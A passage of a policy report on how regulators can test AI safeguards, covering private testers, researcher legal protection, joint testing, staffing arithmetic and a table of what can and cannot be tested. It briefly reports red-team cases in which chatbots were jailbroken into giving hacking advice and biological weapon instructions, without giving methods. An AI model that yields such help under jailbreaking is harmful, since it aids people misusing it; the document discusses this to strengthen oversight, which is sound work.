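Hiring private testers would be the quickest way to add capacity. UK AISI has already worked with one, Irregular, on how test budgets affect results. IFP's $84 million plan would set aside about $7 million for contracts and grants. At the $400,000 per outside test assumed earlier, that would pay for 17 tests if CAISI spent it on nothing else. The same share of CAISI's present budget would pay for three.

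Accreditation would help only if it measured skill. An accrediting body could give applicants an older model with known jailbreaks and count how many they find, which would reveal more than reviewing their paperwork. It would also have to repeat the test often, because skill at breaking last year's safeguards may not carry over to this year's.

Legal protection for researchers would cost even less. Today someone who finds a jailbreak may lose their account or face a lawsuit, and the EU's code protects only evaluators of the companies that signed it. But someone caught misusing a model could claim to have been doing research. A law could address this by protecting only people who register beforehand, keep records of their attempts and promptly report serious findings to the developer or a public body. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far the software industry's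 rules for disclosing flaws could apply to AI safeguards.

Hungary has proposed a more intrusive arrangement, in which EU safety teams would work inside the leading AI companies. Amodei committed Anthropic to something similar in September 2026, days after the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, though with third-party evaluators instead of officials. People inside a company could see a model months before launch and wouldn't have to squeeze a test into the final week. They would be expensive. Five people at each of ten developers, at IFP's rate, would cost

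5 × 10 × $350,000 = $17.5 million a year

which is more than CAISI's whole budget. The leading companies are also mostly American, and an administration that objected to British testers seeing new models early might well object to European officials moving in. Rotating the staff every year or two would reduce the risk that they come to identify with the company, but each newcomer would have to learn its systems from the beginning.

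Joint testing has a longer record. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. UK AISI has since made agreements with Germany and Australia, and an international network of testing bodies met in Seoul in July 2026. Sharing the work saves money and lets a small country draw on another's weapons experts, but one partner can delay the rest. Each extra institute with access to an unguarded model also adds a place where something can go wrong, as it did in UK AISI's cyber test in July 2026. UK AISI has since changed the security of its testing systems.

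Covert checks like GAO's are the most independent option because the developer doesn't know a test is happening. They are also quick enough for a regulator to repeat regularly, even with time for planning and expert advice. But the regulator would learn nothing about a model before its release, and little about which safeguard had failed.

### The comparison with financial audit

Companies have long chosen and paid the accountants who audit their books. The weakness of that arrangement became widely known in 2001, when the American energy company Enron collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor, and created a board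 that inspects auditors and charges public companies to cover its costs.

Most of this would also apply to AI. A law could bar firms from testing safeguards they helped design, and a public body could repeat a sample of private tests to check whether the testers had missed anything.

But an auditor checks last year's accounts, which no longer change, against detailed rules that took decades to develop. Safeguard testers have no agreed standard for how hard they should try to break a model, and their results can become outdated with the next update or the next published technique. They also work in a much smaller market. An accountant who loses one client has thousands of other potential clients, whereas a firm that specialises in breaking leading AI models has perhaps a dozen and therefore a strong reason not to offend any of them. This makes it more important than in accounting that a regulator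 assigns the tester.

### Whether testing can keep up with releases

A small team can find a chatbot with weak safeguards. In spring 2026, UK AISI's red team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking advice from it. A program sent another chatbot thousands of questions until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon. On this evidence, even the AI Office's 36 people could check every major chatbot several times a year and identify those that fall below a reasonable minimum. Optimists can also point out that a regulator doesn't have to test everything, since the possibility of a test gives every developer a reason to prepare.

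Testing strong products is slower, and it gets slower as they improve. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and each model needs six people for 20 working days before launch and another ten days to check the repairs:

first tests: 40 × 6 × 20 = 4,800 working days

retests: 40 × 6 × 10 = 2,400 working days

At 200 working days per person a year, 7,200 days of work a year would take 36 people, which is the AI Office's entire evaluation unit. Nobody would be left to read developers' reports, investigate incidents or take a product off the market.

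Hiring more people takes time as well. After the new British government broke up UK AISI's parent department in July 2026, Lionel Tarassenko told fellow members of the House of Lords that he estimated such a reorganisation takes 12 months, as long as "three generations of frontier AI models", Computer Weekly reported. In September the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute had taken almost two months to offer it a meeting, and then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess. That may only be poor scheduling, but MPs are the institute's main public check. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that public bodies' spending and staff for AI safety are not growing as fast as private AI development.

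The pessimists have the better argument about the most capable models, where a failure could do the most damage. Regulators can still use small teams well by screening every product with short tests and saving long tests for models that pass and could give substantial new help to someone misusing them.

### What regulators can do, buy or only hope for

The parts of a safeguard test differ greatly in difficulty:

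| Part of the test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trying plain harmful requests and known jailbreaks on public products | A regulator can do it now |
| Covert checks by people who adapt to each reply | A regulator can do it now |
| Repeating a reported jailbreak after a repair | A regulator can do it now, if it has the original prompts |
| A search of several weeks for a universal jailbreak | UK AISI can do it; most others would have to commission it |
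| Checking whether technical answers about weapons are right | A regulator can commission it from cleared experts |
| Measuring uplift with human volunteers | A regulator can commission it, but the result may arrive after the next model |
| Estimating the yearly harm that safeguards prevent | Nobody can do it reliably |
| Showing that no serious jailbreak remains | Nobody can do it |
| Showing that an open-weight model's safeguards will survive determined retraining | Nobody can do it reliably |

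With more money, some of the items in the middle of the table would rank higher. CAISI could run its own long searches if it had a budget like Britain's, and the AI Office could keep experts on contract instead of recruiting them after a crisis begins.

The items in the last three rows require better science. In October 2026 UK AISI tested open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but its effects might not survive retraining. In November the institute said that safety methods in general have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).
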